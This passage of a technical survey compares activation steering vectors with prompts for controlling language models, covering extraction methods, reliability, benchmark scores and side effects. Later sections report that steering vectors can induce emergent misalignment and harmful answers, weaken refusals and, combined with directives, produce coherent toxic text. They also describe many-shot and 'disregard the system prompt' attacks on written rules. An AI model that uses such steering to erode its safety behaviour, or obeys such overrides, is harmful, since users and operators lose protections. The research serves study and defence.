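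Suppose the formal texts were also longer, and the second entry of each activation reflected length. The vector would then make answers longer as well as more formal. Adding more pairs with the same flaw would not help, because averaging removes only differences that vary from pair to pair.

A steering vector can encode the answer letter as well as the intended behaviour. If "A" were always the desired answer, the vector would partly encode "answer A". If each letter is the desired answer half the time, its contributions cancel. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations could always be separated by whether the text ended in "A" or "B", so they checked whether activations also separated by behaviour. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this separation appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

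*AutoLexSteer* (2026) controls such differences when the aim is to replace one word with another. For "bank" and "treasury", a language model generates clues that fit both words, such as "money", and clues that fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds". Both prompts contain the shared clues, so the subtraction should leave mainly what distinguishes the two words.

### Principal components and linear probes

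*Representation Engineering* (2023) starts from similar pairs but, instead of the mean, uses the first principal component of their normalised differences, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. If topic varies more than formality, the component may capture topic. The component's sign is also arbitrary, since $u$ and $-u$ describe the same line, so the method needs labels to determine which way to steer.

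Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which can remove the direction the pairs have in common, the one being sought. In the example above (leaving out normalisation), subtracting the mean from $(4,1)$ and $(2,1)$ leaves $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The first component is then $(1,0)$, the direction in which the two pairs differ. With many pairs, one can avoid this by reversing the order of subtraction in half of them, so that the differences average about zero.

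A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies an activation by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant. Training it requires labelled activations but not matched pairs, and $w$ can serve as the steering vector. However, $w$ is trained to tell two groups of activations apart, not to move an activation from one group to the other.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compares difference in means with *linear discriminant analysis*, which divides out the variation within each group. Suppose the group means differ by $(3,1)$, and that within each group the first entry has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The discriminant direction is then $(3/9,\;1/0.25)$, or about $(0.33,\,4)$. This direction separates the groups well, but adding it would barely change the first entry, where the means differ most.

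Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method, avoids this problem by using probes only to choose attention heads. It then shifts those heads' activations along the difference in means.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and trained vectors

A *sparse autoencoder* can find thousands of directions without labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a large set:

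$$h\approx b+\sum_k f_k(h)\,d_k$$

For any one activation $h$, most of the strengths $f_k(h)$ are zero. Each direction $d_k$ with its strength is a *feature*. Training requires a large collection of activations, and afterwards a person or a language model has to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. To steer, someone picks a feature whose description fits the concept and uses its $d_k$ as the vector. The description may be wrong, and even if it is right, a feature that responds to text about a concept may not make the model write about that concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) adds that a feature for the desired concept is not guaranteed to exist.

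Gradient descent can instead train a vector directly on examples of the desired output. The objective is the same as for a soft prompt, but software adds the vector to an activation instead of placing it in the text sequence. This optimises the vector's effect on the output rather than its correlation with that output. But training favours any change that makes the sample answers more probable, so if they all open with the same phrase, the vector may mostly produce that phrase. Bao and colleagues found that the result also depends on which tokens the vector will steer.

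### Vectors written by another network

Each new trained vector normally requires new data and another training run. Sun and colleagues instead trained a network, *HyperSteer*, to produce vectors from descriptions such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". HyperSteer starts as a copy of the language model with some of its later layers removed. It takes the description as input and uses cross-attention to draw on the steered model's activations for the user's prompt. An MLP turns HyperSteer's last activation into a vector, which is added to the steered model's activations at one layer and every token position. Training adjusts HyperSteer so that the steered model assigns a high probability to a sample answer that follows the description.

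The training data had about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 prompts for each. HyperSteer's performance on descriptions not in its training data rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training descriptions. When trained on all of them, it did better than the best earlier type of vector, which was trained separately for each description. In Gemma 2 2B, HyperSteer scored 0.61 out of 2 on unseen descriptions when it had access to the user's prompt through cross-attention, and 0.37 when it used the description alone.

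The descriptions came from labels for sparse-autoencoder features, so they include any errors in those labels. Sun and colleagues also found that vectors for different concepts resembled one another when the prompts shared a template or sentence structure. HyperSteer's vectors therefore reflect the form of the text as well as the concept.

HyperSteer's vector depends on the prompt, but the method still makes only one addition at one layer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a newer method, FLAS, which learns a velocity at each point in activation space for a given concept. An activation can then follow a curved path instead of a straight line.

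### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect a single vector to work is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which this holds approximately for some concepts, from a strong version, in which it holds for all or nearly all of them.

Steering works best if a concept's direction is the same in every context and moving further along it strengthens the concept. The direction should also be perpendicular to those of other concepts, so that changing one concept doesn't change the others.

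There is good reason to expect transformers to represent some concepts as directions in their activations. Transformers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which can easily read or change a direction, and normalisation discards an activation's length but keeps its direction. Researchers have also found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal that both predict the concept and change the model's behaviour.

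Other findings are reasons not to rely on it everywhere. Some small recurrent networks use an activation's length to distinguish between items, so moving further along a direction gives a different item instead of more of the same one. Some concepts in language models take up several dimensions. For instance, if a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, no single direction could mean "one day later". Directions also overlap. In one experiment that Braun cites, steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Braun concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, while the weak version has plenty of support.

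### How often vectors fail on single inputs

A vector that works well on average can still push the model the wrong way on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called such inputs *anti-steerable* and found that they made up almost half of many datasets. Part of the variation between inputs arose because the model was easier to steer towards some answer options than others, even though the training data was balanced between them.

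In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better prompts for extracting the vector would help. They used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviours such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. Their extraction prompts could include any or all of an answer at the end, an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and five worked examples. A contrast requires at least one of these, which leaves seven combinations.

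For each test question, they measured how far steering raised the score of the desired answer relative to the other one, just before the softmax:

$$\Delta m=\big[s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}}-\big[s(y^+)-s(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$\Delta m$ can be positive even if the answer does not change. If the relative score rises from $-1$ to $-0.2$, steering has helped, but the other answer still scores higher.

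All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. But depending on the type, steering moved between 29% and 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction. This share varied even more between behaviours, from 3% in one dataset to 50% in another. For some prompt types, the average effect on the six least steerable datasets was negative.

Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some difference is expected, because activations just before the answer are used to predict the answer, while those at the answer are used to predict what follows it. Still, vectors pointing in quite different directions performed about equally well, so a vector's success is weak evidence that the model itself represents the concept with that direction.

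### Measures that predicted success

Two measurements on the training activations predicted which behaviours Braun and colleagues could steer. One is how closely the individual differences agree in direction with the final vector. In the two-dimensional example, the differences $(4,1)$ and $(2,1)$ both have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their average, $v=(3,1)$. The differences $(4,-3)$ and $(2,5)$ would give the same $v$, but their similarities to it would be only 0.57 and 0.65, so this disagreement can't be detected from $v$ alone.

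The other measurement is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Take the dot product of every activation with $v$, and let $\mu_+$, $\mu_-$, $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ be the means and variances of the results in each group. The *discriminability index* is

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

The formal texts in the example give 17 and 13, and the informal ones give 4 and 6. The means are 15 and 5 and the variances are 4 and 1, so $d'$ is about 6.3, which means the two groups are very clearly separated. Higher agreement and higher $d'$ were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved in the wrong direction.

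Where steering a behaviour is unreliable, collecting more pairs of the same kind would probably not help. In Braun's thesis, vectors from 150 pairs already had cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most datasets. Braun's explanation is that adding a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a more complicated way. The correlations fit this explanation, but they would also appear if the questions tested some behaviours poorly. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and a single model, released in 2023.

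A direction can separate activations at a layer without steering the model when added there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a linear probe classified activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet vectors added at early layers had no effect. A better predictor was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct next token first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, the highest such score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

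Billa divides concepts at a given layer into three groups. If a small trained MLP cannot recover the answer from the activation, the layer does not yet represent the concept and no steering method should work there. If the MLP can recover the answer but the logit lens cannot, the information is present but difference in means does not work. If both can recover it, difference in means usually works. Billa calls the second group nonlinearly encoded, but the linear probe's success suggests that at least some of these concepts have a direction that is not aligned with the model's output.

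This can make a middle layer, which is a common choice, a poor place to steer. When Billa steered Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris at layer 22 of 26, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13 had no effect. But refusal separated well at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and steering worked there.

The high correlations should be discounted somewhat. Billa measured success by the probability of a single next token, which is close to what the logit lens measures, so the method may do less well for style or behaviour over a whole answer. Concepts that score near zero on both measures also raise the correlation. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones. Gender was one exception to the pattern. The logit lens was right half the time, but steering raised the probability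 of "she" by only about one percentage point. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, but that seems to leave plenty of room for an increase.

### Vectors from optimised text

Another way to get a vector is to take a piece of text that changes the model's behaviour and subtract the activations without the text from those with it. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used software to find the text. Akar first made a difference-in-means vector from German and English versions of the same instructions and answers. Adding this vector at four layers, at the chat markers between the user's prompt and the answer, gave the target activations. The software then searched for 20 tokens that, when appended to the prompt, would bring the activations at those markers as close as possible to the targets. At each of 250 steps, it used gradients to shortlist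 replacement tokens, tried 512 candidates and kept the best.

With the optimised text, four small models answered 87% to 100% of 30 English prompts in German. Akar then converted the text back into a vector in Gemma 2 2B by measuring how each prompt's text changed the activations at the markers. The average of these changes produced German answers for 67% of prompts at a coefficient of 1 and 80% at a coefficient of 2, compared with 90% for the original vector. Using each prompt's own change gave only 50% and 63%, perhaps because averaging removes the quirks of individual texts. Akar tested the average on the same 30 prompts used to compute it, so it might do worse on new ones.

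The search targeted an existing steering vector, so it still needs contrasting texts to produce that vector. Akar also tried a search without contrasting texts, which looked for text that makes the model begin with a fixed German sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, the text it found produced German answers for only 37% of prompts, compared with 87% when the search targeted the vector's activations.

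## Which controls a language model better, a prompt or a steering vector, and at what cost?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts and steering vectors on making a model bring an unrelated concept into its answers. Prompts did far better than vectors from difference in means or sparse autoencoders. Researchers have since trained vectors that score much closer to prompts on this benchmark, and in other tasks vectors sometimes have the stronger effect. But vectors usually damage the rest of the answer more than prompts do.

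### How AxBench scores an answer

AxBench uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are automatically written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the model answers ten everyday requests in at most 128 tokens each. For the prompt, another language model turns the concept's description into an instruction, which goes before the request. For each vector, the researchers tried 14 coefficients, chose the best one on five of the requests and scored it on the other five.

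A judge model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for relevance to the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/r+1/f}$$

Suppose the request is for a poem about spring and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent poem about spring on the bridge gets 2 each for the concept, the request and fluency, so it scores 2 overall. If the poem only hints at the bridge, the concept rating falls to 1 and the overall score is $3/(1+0.5+0.5)=1.5$. A fluent tribute to the bridge that ignores spring gets 2, 0 and 2. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0 because $1/r$ grows without limit as $r$ approaches 0. A good poem about spring that leaves out the bridge also scores 0. A method that averages 0.18 may therefore have scored 2 on 9% of the requests and 0 on the rest.

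The judge's ratings are imperfect, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. When five people each rated 30 answers, the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57).

### Scores for prompts and vectors

The table gives overall scores at layer 20. The first four rows come from AxBench. The fifth comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), in which Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors with a method called RePS. The last comes from the HyperSteer paper by Sun and colleagues.

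| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer, on concepts from its training data | 0.742 | 1.091 |

AxBench also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, and the ranking was very different from the one for steering. Linear probes and difference in means were among the best detectors, but the probes' directions scored only 0.091 and 0.108 for steering. This fits the earlier point that a direction can separate two groups of activations without being a good direction for steering.

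RePS trains a vector on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept ($y^c$) and one without it ($y$). While software adds the vector $v$, training raises the difference

$$\Delta^{+}=\frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c\mid x,\,h+\alpha v)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y\mid x,\,h+\alpha v)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The factor $\beta$ is at least 1 and is larger if the unsteered model considers the answer with the concept unlikely. Training also practises the reverse case, in which software removes the activation's component along $v$ and the answer without the concept should become more probable. One vector can then either bring in a concept or suppress it.

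Simpler changes to training accounted for much of the progress. In AxBench, a vector trained only to make sample answers more probable scored 0.001 and 0.024. Wu, Yu and colleagues reached 0.568 and 0.788 with the same kind of objective. They randomly varied the coefficient during training, which made training more stable, and searched for good settings separately for each method. A vector's low benchmark score may therefore reflect poor training more than any limit on what one vector can do.

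HyperSteer scores slightly higher than prompts in the table, but it was trained on the same 500 concepts, though with different requests. On 500 new concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompts scored 0.762 and 1.091. Prompts need no training for either set of concepts.

The comparison also depends on the layer. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the RePS vectors beat prompts by 0.756 to 0.698. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, they lost by 0.624 to 1.072. (A prompt does not act at one layer, but AxBench has a separate list of concepts for each layer, so the prompt's score varies a little as well.)

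Prompts also beat steering vectors in larger, newer models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B on 100 concepts, with answers of up to 768 tokens. Prompts scored 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model, while RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. The vectors therefore scored 82% to 83% as high as the prompts, the same ratio as for both Gemma 2 models in the table. The ratio may match by coincidence, since the concept lists and answer lengths differed between the two generations, but these results show no sign that prompts lose their lead as models grow.

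Prompts probably lead in part because developers train chat models to follow written instructions but give them no comparable training for vectors added to the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) say in *Steering LLMs?* that instruction training can make the comparison seem unfair, but they grant that it matters for practical use.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. A feature can only score well if its description is right, because the judge checks whether the answers contain the described concept. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about sport in general, many of the answers will get 0. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of relying on descriptions written by a language model. A feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with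 that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum.

With these labels, features in Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several forums, but below prompts. Features were rated nearly as high as prompts for the concept alone, so most of the remaining gap came from relevance and fluency. Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of concepts, since the procedure keeps only the features that match a tag well, and prompts also scored higher on these simple tags than on AxBench's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave some answers a concept score of 0 even though they plainly contained the concept.

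### Style and topic in summaries

Few users want what AxBench tests, such as a poem about spring that mentions a bridge. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested a more ordinary task, summarising a text with a certain topical focus, sentiment or reading level. It also included toxicity as a target, to see what happens when a vector works against a model's safety training. Summaries were limited to 50 tokens for messenger chats, 150 for news articles and 300 for scientific papers. The 13 models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

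The vectors were differences in means from 100 pairs of texts, added at middle to late layers. Each prompt combined the standard request for a summary with a directive, such as to use simple language. The table gives average results on news articles for the smallest Llama model, which has a billion parameters. The prompt and the positive coefficients are meant to make the summary more focused on the topic, more positive in tone, simpler in language, or more toxic.

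| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt with directive | Vector, coefficient 1 | Vector, coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical focus | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (0 is neutral) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With a coefficient of 1, the vector had about the same effect as the directive. Doubling the coefficient greatly increased the effect on topic and sentiment but made the language harder again. When the aim was harder language, the directive raised the difficulty to 7.19, while the vector reached only 6.69 at a coefficient of −2. In larger models, prompts improved more than vectors did, and the two methods had about the same effect.

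A vector's coefficient can always be raised, so a stronger effect means little unless the summary is still good. Braun and colleagues compared the summaries with reference summaries and measured how repetitive they were and how well a language model could predict them. The directives hardly changed these scores. Vectors had little effect on quality at small coefficients but reduced it substantially above 2 in either direction, and the toxicity vector did so above 1.

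The damage came in two stages. The model first invented facts that suited the vector. A vector for positive sentiment, for example, sometimes produced happy events that were not in the article. Vectors for reading level caused fewer inventions, presumably because one can simplify a sentence without changing what it reports. At higher coefficients, the model repeated words associated with the vector. Toxicity vectors had little effect at moderate coefficients, and at large ones they mostly produced loops of toxic words. Strong steering damaged the output of larger models less.

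Combining a directive with a vector gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector with a coefficient of 0.5 and a matching directive moved sentiment by about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to do the same. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised an article about a warning on the US debt limit. It wrote "a global economic calamity" when a vector and a directive both pushed for complex language, and "a big economic problem" when both were reversed. At high coefficients the damage from the two methods added up, but at moderate ones the combination gave the best balance between control and quality. The combination also produced toxic text that was still coherent, which neither method did alone, so safety training used as a defence is worth testing against both at once.

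Another way to limit the damage is to steer only when necessary. Before each token, the software measured how far the activation already lay along the line from the undesired examples to the desired ones. If the activation had passed the average of the desired examples, the software did not steer. This reduced the damage but also weakened the steering.

These vectors came from the same method that did so badly on AxBench, and the difference in results is partly due to the task. Every summary has some sentiment and some reading level, so a small shift counts, whereas AxBench gives no credit until the concept appears. The summarisation study's control scores also leave out quality, which AxBench includes in its total. For training, Braun and colleagues used pairs of texts written to differ mainly in one property. AxBench's texts with and without a concept answered different requests, so the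 subtraction also picked up differences between the requests. The summarisation study tried only one prompt instruction per direction, and more forceful wording might have had more effect.

### What steering damages

Steering can harm more than relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a set of tests, and applied it to 23 methods in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The tests measure relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, and how well the model follows instructions that a program can check. They also measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

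The researchers combined the eleven results by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging them. A loss of 0.2 in fluency, which is rated from 0 to 2, counts as 0.1, and so does a fall of ten percentage points in accuracy on mathematics problems. They then compared this average loss with the rise in the concept rating as they varied each method's coefficient.

Some activation-steering methods raised the concept rating more than a prompt did, but in either model, any method that did so, vectors included, also did more damage. The strongest method, which is trained to imitate a prompt's effect on activations, raised the rating by 1.30 in the 9B model, with average damage of 0.12. With most methods, larger effects came with more damage. Trained vectors generally did less damage for a given effect than vectors made by subtraction or taken from sparse autoencoders.

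To check whether the result depended on weighting all eleven tests equally, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, prompts remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of the draws for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few tests, the figure dropped to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about a single ability might therefore find a vector that beats the prompt.

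The table gives the changes for five methods in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over 50 concepts, with requests in English. All ratings run from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the improvement in the overall AxBench score that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Rise in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
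|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed sentence with the concept filled in | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |

The RePS vector included the concept almost as well as the better prompt but reduced relevance more than four times as much. The other prompt, a fixed sentence, told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense, and the model evidently followed this instruction. A badly worded prompt can thus reduce relevance about as much as a vector, though both prompts left the text fluent.

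The vectors still brought in the concept when the language changed, but with larger losses of relevance and fluency. HyperSteer still raised the concept rating by about 0.8, while its loss of relevance doubled to 0.72 and its loss of fluency almost tripled to 0.45. A developer who checked only whether the concept appears would miss these losses.

Difference in means did poorly here even though the training pairs answered the same requests, so AxBench's mismatched texts were not the only cause of the method's low scores there. But this test may have put vectors at a different disadvantage, because the researchers used one coefficient for all concepts, whereas each concept had its own in AxBench. A coefficient that is right on average is too strong for some concepts and too weak for others, so tuning it for each concept would probably have narrowed the gap.

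Weak steering with some vectors slightly improved the 2B model's accuracy on knowledge questions, an ability unrelated to the steered concepts. The gain disappeared or became a loss when the researchers reversed the vector. It therefore depended on the vector's direction, and not just any small disturbance would have produced it. The researchers suggest that the concept directions overlap with directions the model uses to answer questions.

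### Unintended changes in conduct

A steering vector can also change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the vector's purpose. Fine-tuning a model on examples of bad conduct in one narrow field, such as writing insecure code, may make it behave badly in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can cause the same effect.

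Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran both the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts. They computed the average difference between the two models' activations at each layer and added the resulting vectors to the original model. They then used two standard safety tests with 16 categories of harmful request to measure how often each model gave harmful, coherent answers. The unsteered model almost never did. The steered model did so in all 16 categories, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's harmful answers also tended to include stray code, which was less common in the steered model's answers.

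Vectors made from three other narrow kinds of bad examples, including poor medical and financial advice, had similar effects. The rate of harmful answers rose with the coefficient, then fell as the text became incoherent. The rate also varied widely with model size and layer. Middle to late layers usually had the strongest effect.

All these vectors came from models trained on bad conduct, so they don't show that a vector for formality would make a model harmful. But Cao and colleagues cite one study in which even random vectors weakened refusals, and another in which vectors that enforced an output format made models easier to attack. They compare vectors with fine-tuning, so their results don't settle whether a vector is riskier than a prompt with the same aim. Someone who uses a vector for style should repeat the model's safety tests with the vector switched on.

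### Do prompts fade while vectors last?

An instruction at the start of a long conversation plausibly loses influence as it competes with more text for attention. A vector avoids this problem because software can add it at full strength for every new token, which is a common argument for using vectors. But earlier answers that followed the instruction also remain in the context as examples of the desired behaviour, which may offset some of the loss.

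In the paper that introduced RePS, Wu and colleagues ran a test that was designed to study attacks but also bears on this argument. They gave Gemma 3 12B a rule in the system prompt, the text that an operator supplies before the user's messages. The attacker then filled the user's message with many example questions and answers that broke the rule. In a second version, the rule came after the user's message, just before the answer. A third version replaced the written rule with a RePS vector that had the same purpose, applied to the last 100 tokens of the input and to the answer.

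As the number of examples grew, the rule at the start became much less effective than the vector, while the rule at the end did about as well as the vector. So an early instruction can become less effective in a long context, but moving it to the end may fix this without access to activations. The test doesn't show whether distance or contradiction weakened the early rule, because each additional example both lengthened the context and showed the model breaking the rule. In an ordinary conversation, most of the text between the instruction and the answer does not contradict the instruction.

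Putting the rule last did not help against a more direct attack, in which the user told the model to disregard the system prompt. The table gives the overall scores for 20 rules under this attack. Scores range from 0 to 2 and combine how well the output follows the rule with its relevance and fluency.

| Control | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
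| Rule after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The written rules failed more often in the larger model. Wu and colleagues explain that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. A steering vector adds no text to the prompt, so the user has no written rule to contradict. Placing the written rule after the user's message also made the model more likely to reveal the rule.

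Without such attacks, written instructions were better at suppression too. A separate test used requests meant to elicit one of 100 concepts that the model was supposed to avoid. Prompts scored 1.297 and 1.258 in the two models, and vectors scored 1.035 and 1.031. The clearest advantage of vectors in these experiments is therefore resistance to a hostile user. There is less evidence here about how long their effect lasts in a friendly conversation.

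A vector that does not fade can cause the opposite problem, because its effects can build up over the answer. Braun and colleagues suggest that skipping unnecessary additions of the vector helps because earlier ones may already have pushed the text far enough. They also saw repetition at high coefficients, which shows that quality can drop even when the vector keeps its full strength. Their longest summaries had 300 tokens and the longest answers in the RePS experiments had 768, which is too short to establish how a vector behaves over a conversation of many thousands of tokens.

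### Practical costs

Saving computing resources is a weak reason to prefer a vector. In a model with 32 layers, where each token's key and value have 4,096 numbers each per layer, a 100-token instruction adds $100\times32\times8{,}192$, or about 26 million, numbers to the KV cache. That is only 2.4% of the cache in a context of 4,096 tokens and 0.6% in one of 16,384. Many current models also share keys and values between heads, which makes the cache smaller.

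The instruction requires some computation at the start and a little more for every generated token. During prefill, the model processes the instruction's 100 tokens, which takes about as many operations as generating 100 tokens, although the work runs in parallel. If many users share a system prompt and it comes first, a server can store the result and skip this step for later users. Attending to the instruction then takes about 50 million operations per new token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a forward pass for one token takes about 14 billion operations, so the increase is around 0.4%. *On representation steering* adds that vectors require additional files to manage and software to integrate.

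Most of the work of using a vector goes into finding it and setting its strength. AxBench tries 14 coefficients on ten requests, so the judge has to rate 140 answers per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths on 20 requests for each feature, or 400 answers. For RePS, the search for the best layer and training settings took 72 training runs per method on the Gemma 2 models and 168 on the Gemma 3 models, though the settings were then used for all concepts. Training examples are cheap by comparison. AxBench used 144 per concept, which cost under one cent in total at less than \$0.00006 each.

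In the SteerScope tests, difference in means and HyperSteer kept much of their effect with only a few examples per concept, while LoRA and several of the stronger trained methods needed far more. However, the network that produces HyperSteer's vectors takes much more compute to train than a single vector.

Prompts take effort to tune too, since someone has to find wording that works. Ostermann and colleagues note that results can change with the phrasing of an instruction and the order of its examples. The two prompts in the SteerScope tests had the same purpose, but one reduced relevance almost three times as much as the other. Still, a person can write and try a new instruction in a minute, on any model that accepts text. Once someone has found a vector, they can adjust its coefficient smoothly, which is useful for properties that come in degrees, such as sentiment. But the vector is specific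 to one model and usually to one layer, so changing models means finding a new vector and tuning its coefficient again.

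## What does a prompt do to activations, and can a vector imitate it?

Prompts usually control a model better than vectors do, so one way to improve a vector is to measure what a prompt does to the activations and imitate it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried this in *Steer Like the LLM*. Their best vectors matched or beat prompts at giving a model a personality trait or a topic, but did less well with instructions about format. Their measurements show that a constant vector only roughly reproduces a prompt's effect on the activations.

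### The difference an instruction makes

Suppose a model answers "Why is the sky blue?" with the instruction "Answer in formal English." in front of the question. To measure the instruction's effect, software runs the model on the finished answer twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracts the activations. Let $x$ be the question alone, $x'$ the question with the instruction, and $y$ the answer that the model wrote with the instruction. At answer token $i$ and layer $\ell$, the difference is

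$$\Delta_i^{\ell}=h_i^{\ell}(x',y)-h_i^{\ell}(x,y)$$

Using the same answer in both runs lines up the tokens but leaves out part of the instruction's influence. The answer's formal opening words appear in both runs, so most of their effect on later tokens cancels.

$\Delta_i^{\ell}$ is the effect accumulated over layers 1 to $\ell$. Heyman and Vandeputte also define a *local* effect, the part that one layer adds by attending to the instruction. To isolate it, they give the layer the answer's activations from the run with the instruction, but replace the instruction tokens' activations with ones from an unsteered run. They then subtract the resulting output from the layer's output in the run with the instruction.

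For example, suppose the accumulated effect is a single number, 2 after layer 9 and 5 after layer 10. The residual stream carries the 2 forward, so layer 10 adds 3. If 1 of that 3 arises because the layer's blocks receive a shifted activation, the remaining 2 is the local effect.

In the three models examined, layers where the local effect was widespread alternated with layers that had almost none, except on the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the layer already chosen for steering with a single vector was either the last one with a large local effect or the one after it. This makes sense because by then most of the instruction's effect is already present in the activations, and one vector can imitate the total.

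### When a prompt reduces to one constant vector

Adding the same vector to every token would reproduce a prompt's accumulated effect at a layer if two assumptions held:

1. The differences at all tokens lie along one direction $z$, so that $\Delta_i=c_i z$ for some number $c_i$.
2. The differences have the same size at every token.

The differences $(4,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0.2,0.1)$ point in the same direction but have different lengths, so they satisfy the first assumption but not the second. The differences $(4,2)$ and $(-2,4)$ have equal lengths but point in different directions.

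The first assumption is plausible if the model represents the requested property as a direction, but the second turned out to be wrong. In layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter and agree with the user) changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all. The effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the answer could either show the trait or not. They observed similar unevenness for other traits and models. This is expected, because each token's query determines how much it attends to the instruction.

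### A probe that sets the strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the single direction but let its coefficient vary between tokens. In their method, *Prompt Steering Replacement* (PSR), a small probe computes the coefficient from the activation it is about to change:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z,\qquad \lambda(h)=\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)$$

The maximum with zero is the ReLU function. Training fits the weights $w$, the constant $b$ and the direction $z$, a total of 8,193 numbers per steered layer if each activation has 4,096 numbers. The user sets the overall strength $\alpha$.

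Take $w=(1,-1)$, $b=-1$, $z=(0.5,1)$ and $\alpha=1$. For the activation $(4,1)$, the probe gives $4-1-1=2$, so the steered activation is $(5,3)$. For $(1,3)$, it gives $-3$, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the activation doesn't change.

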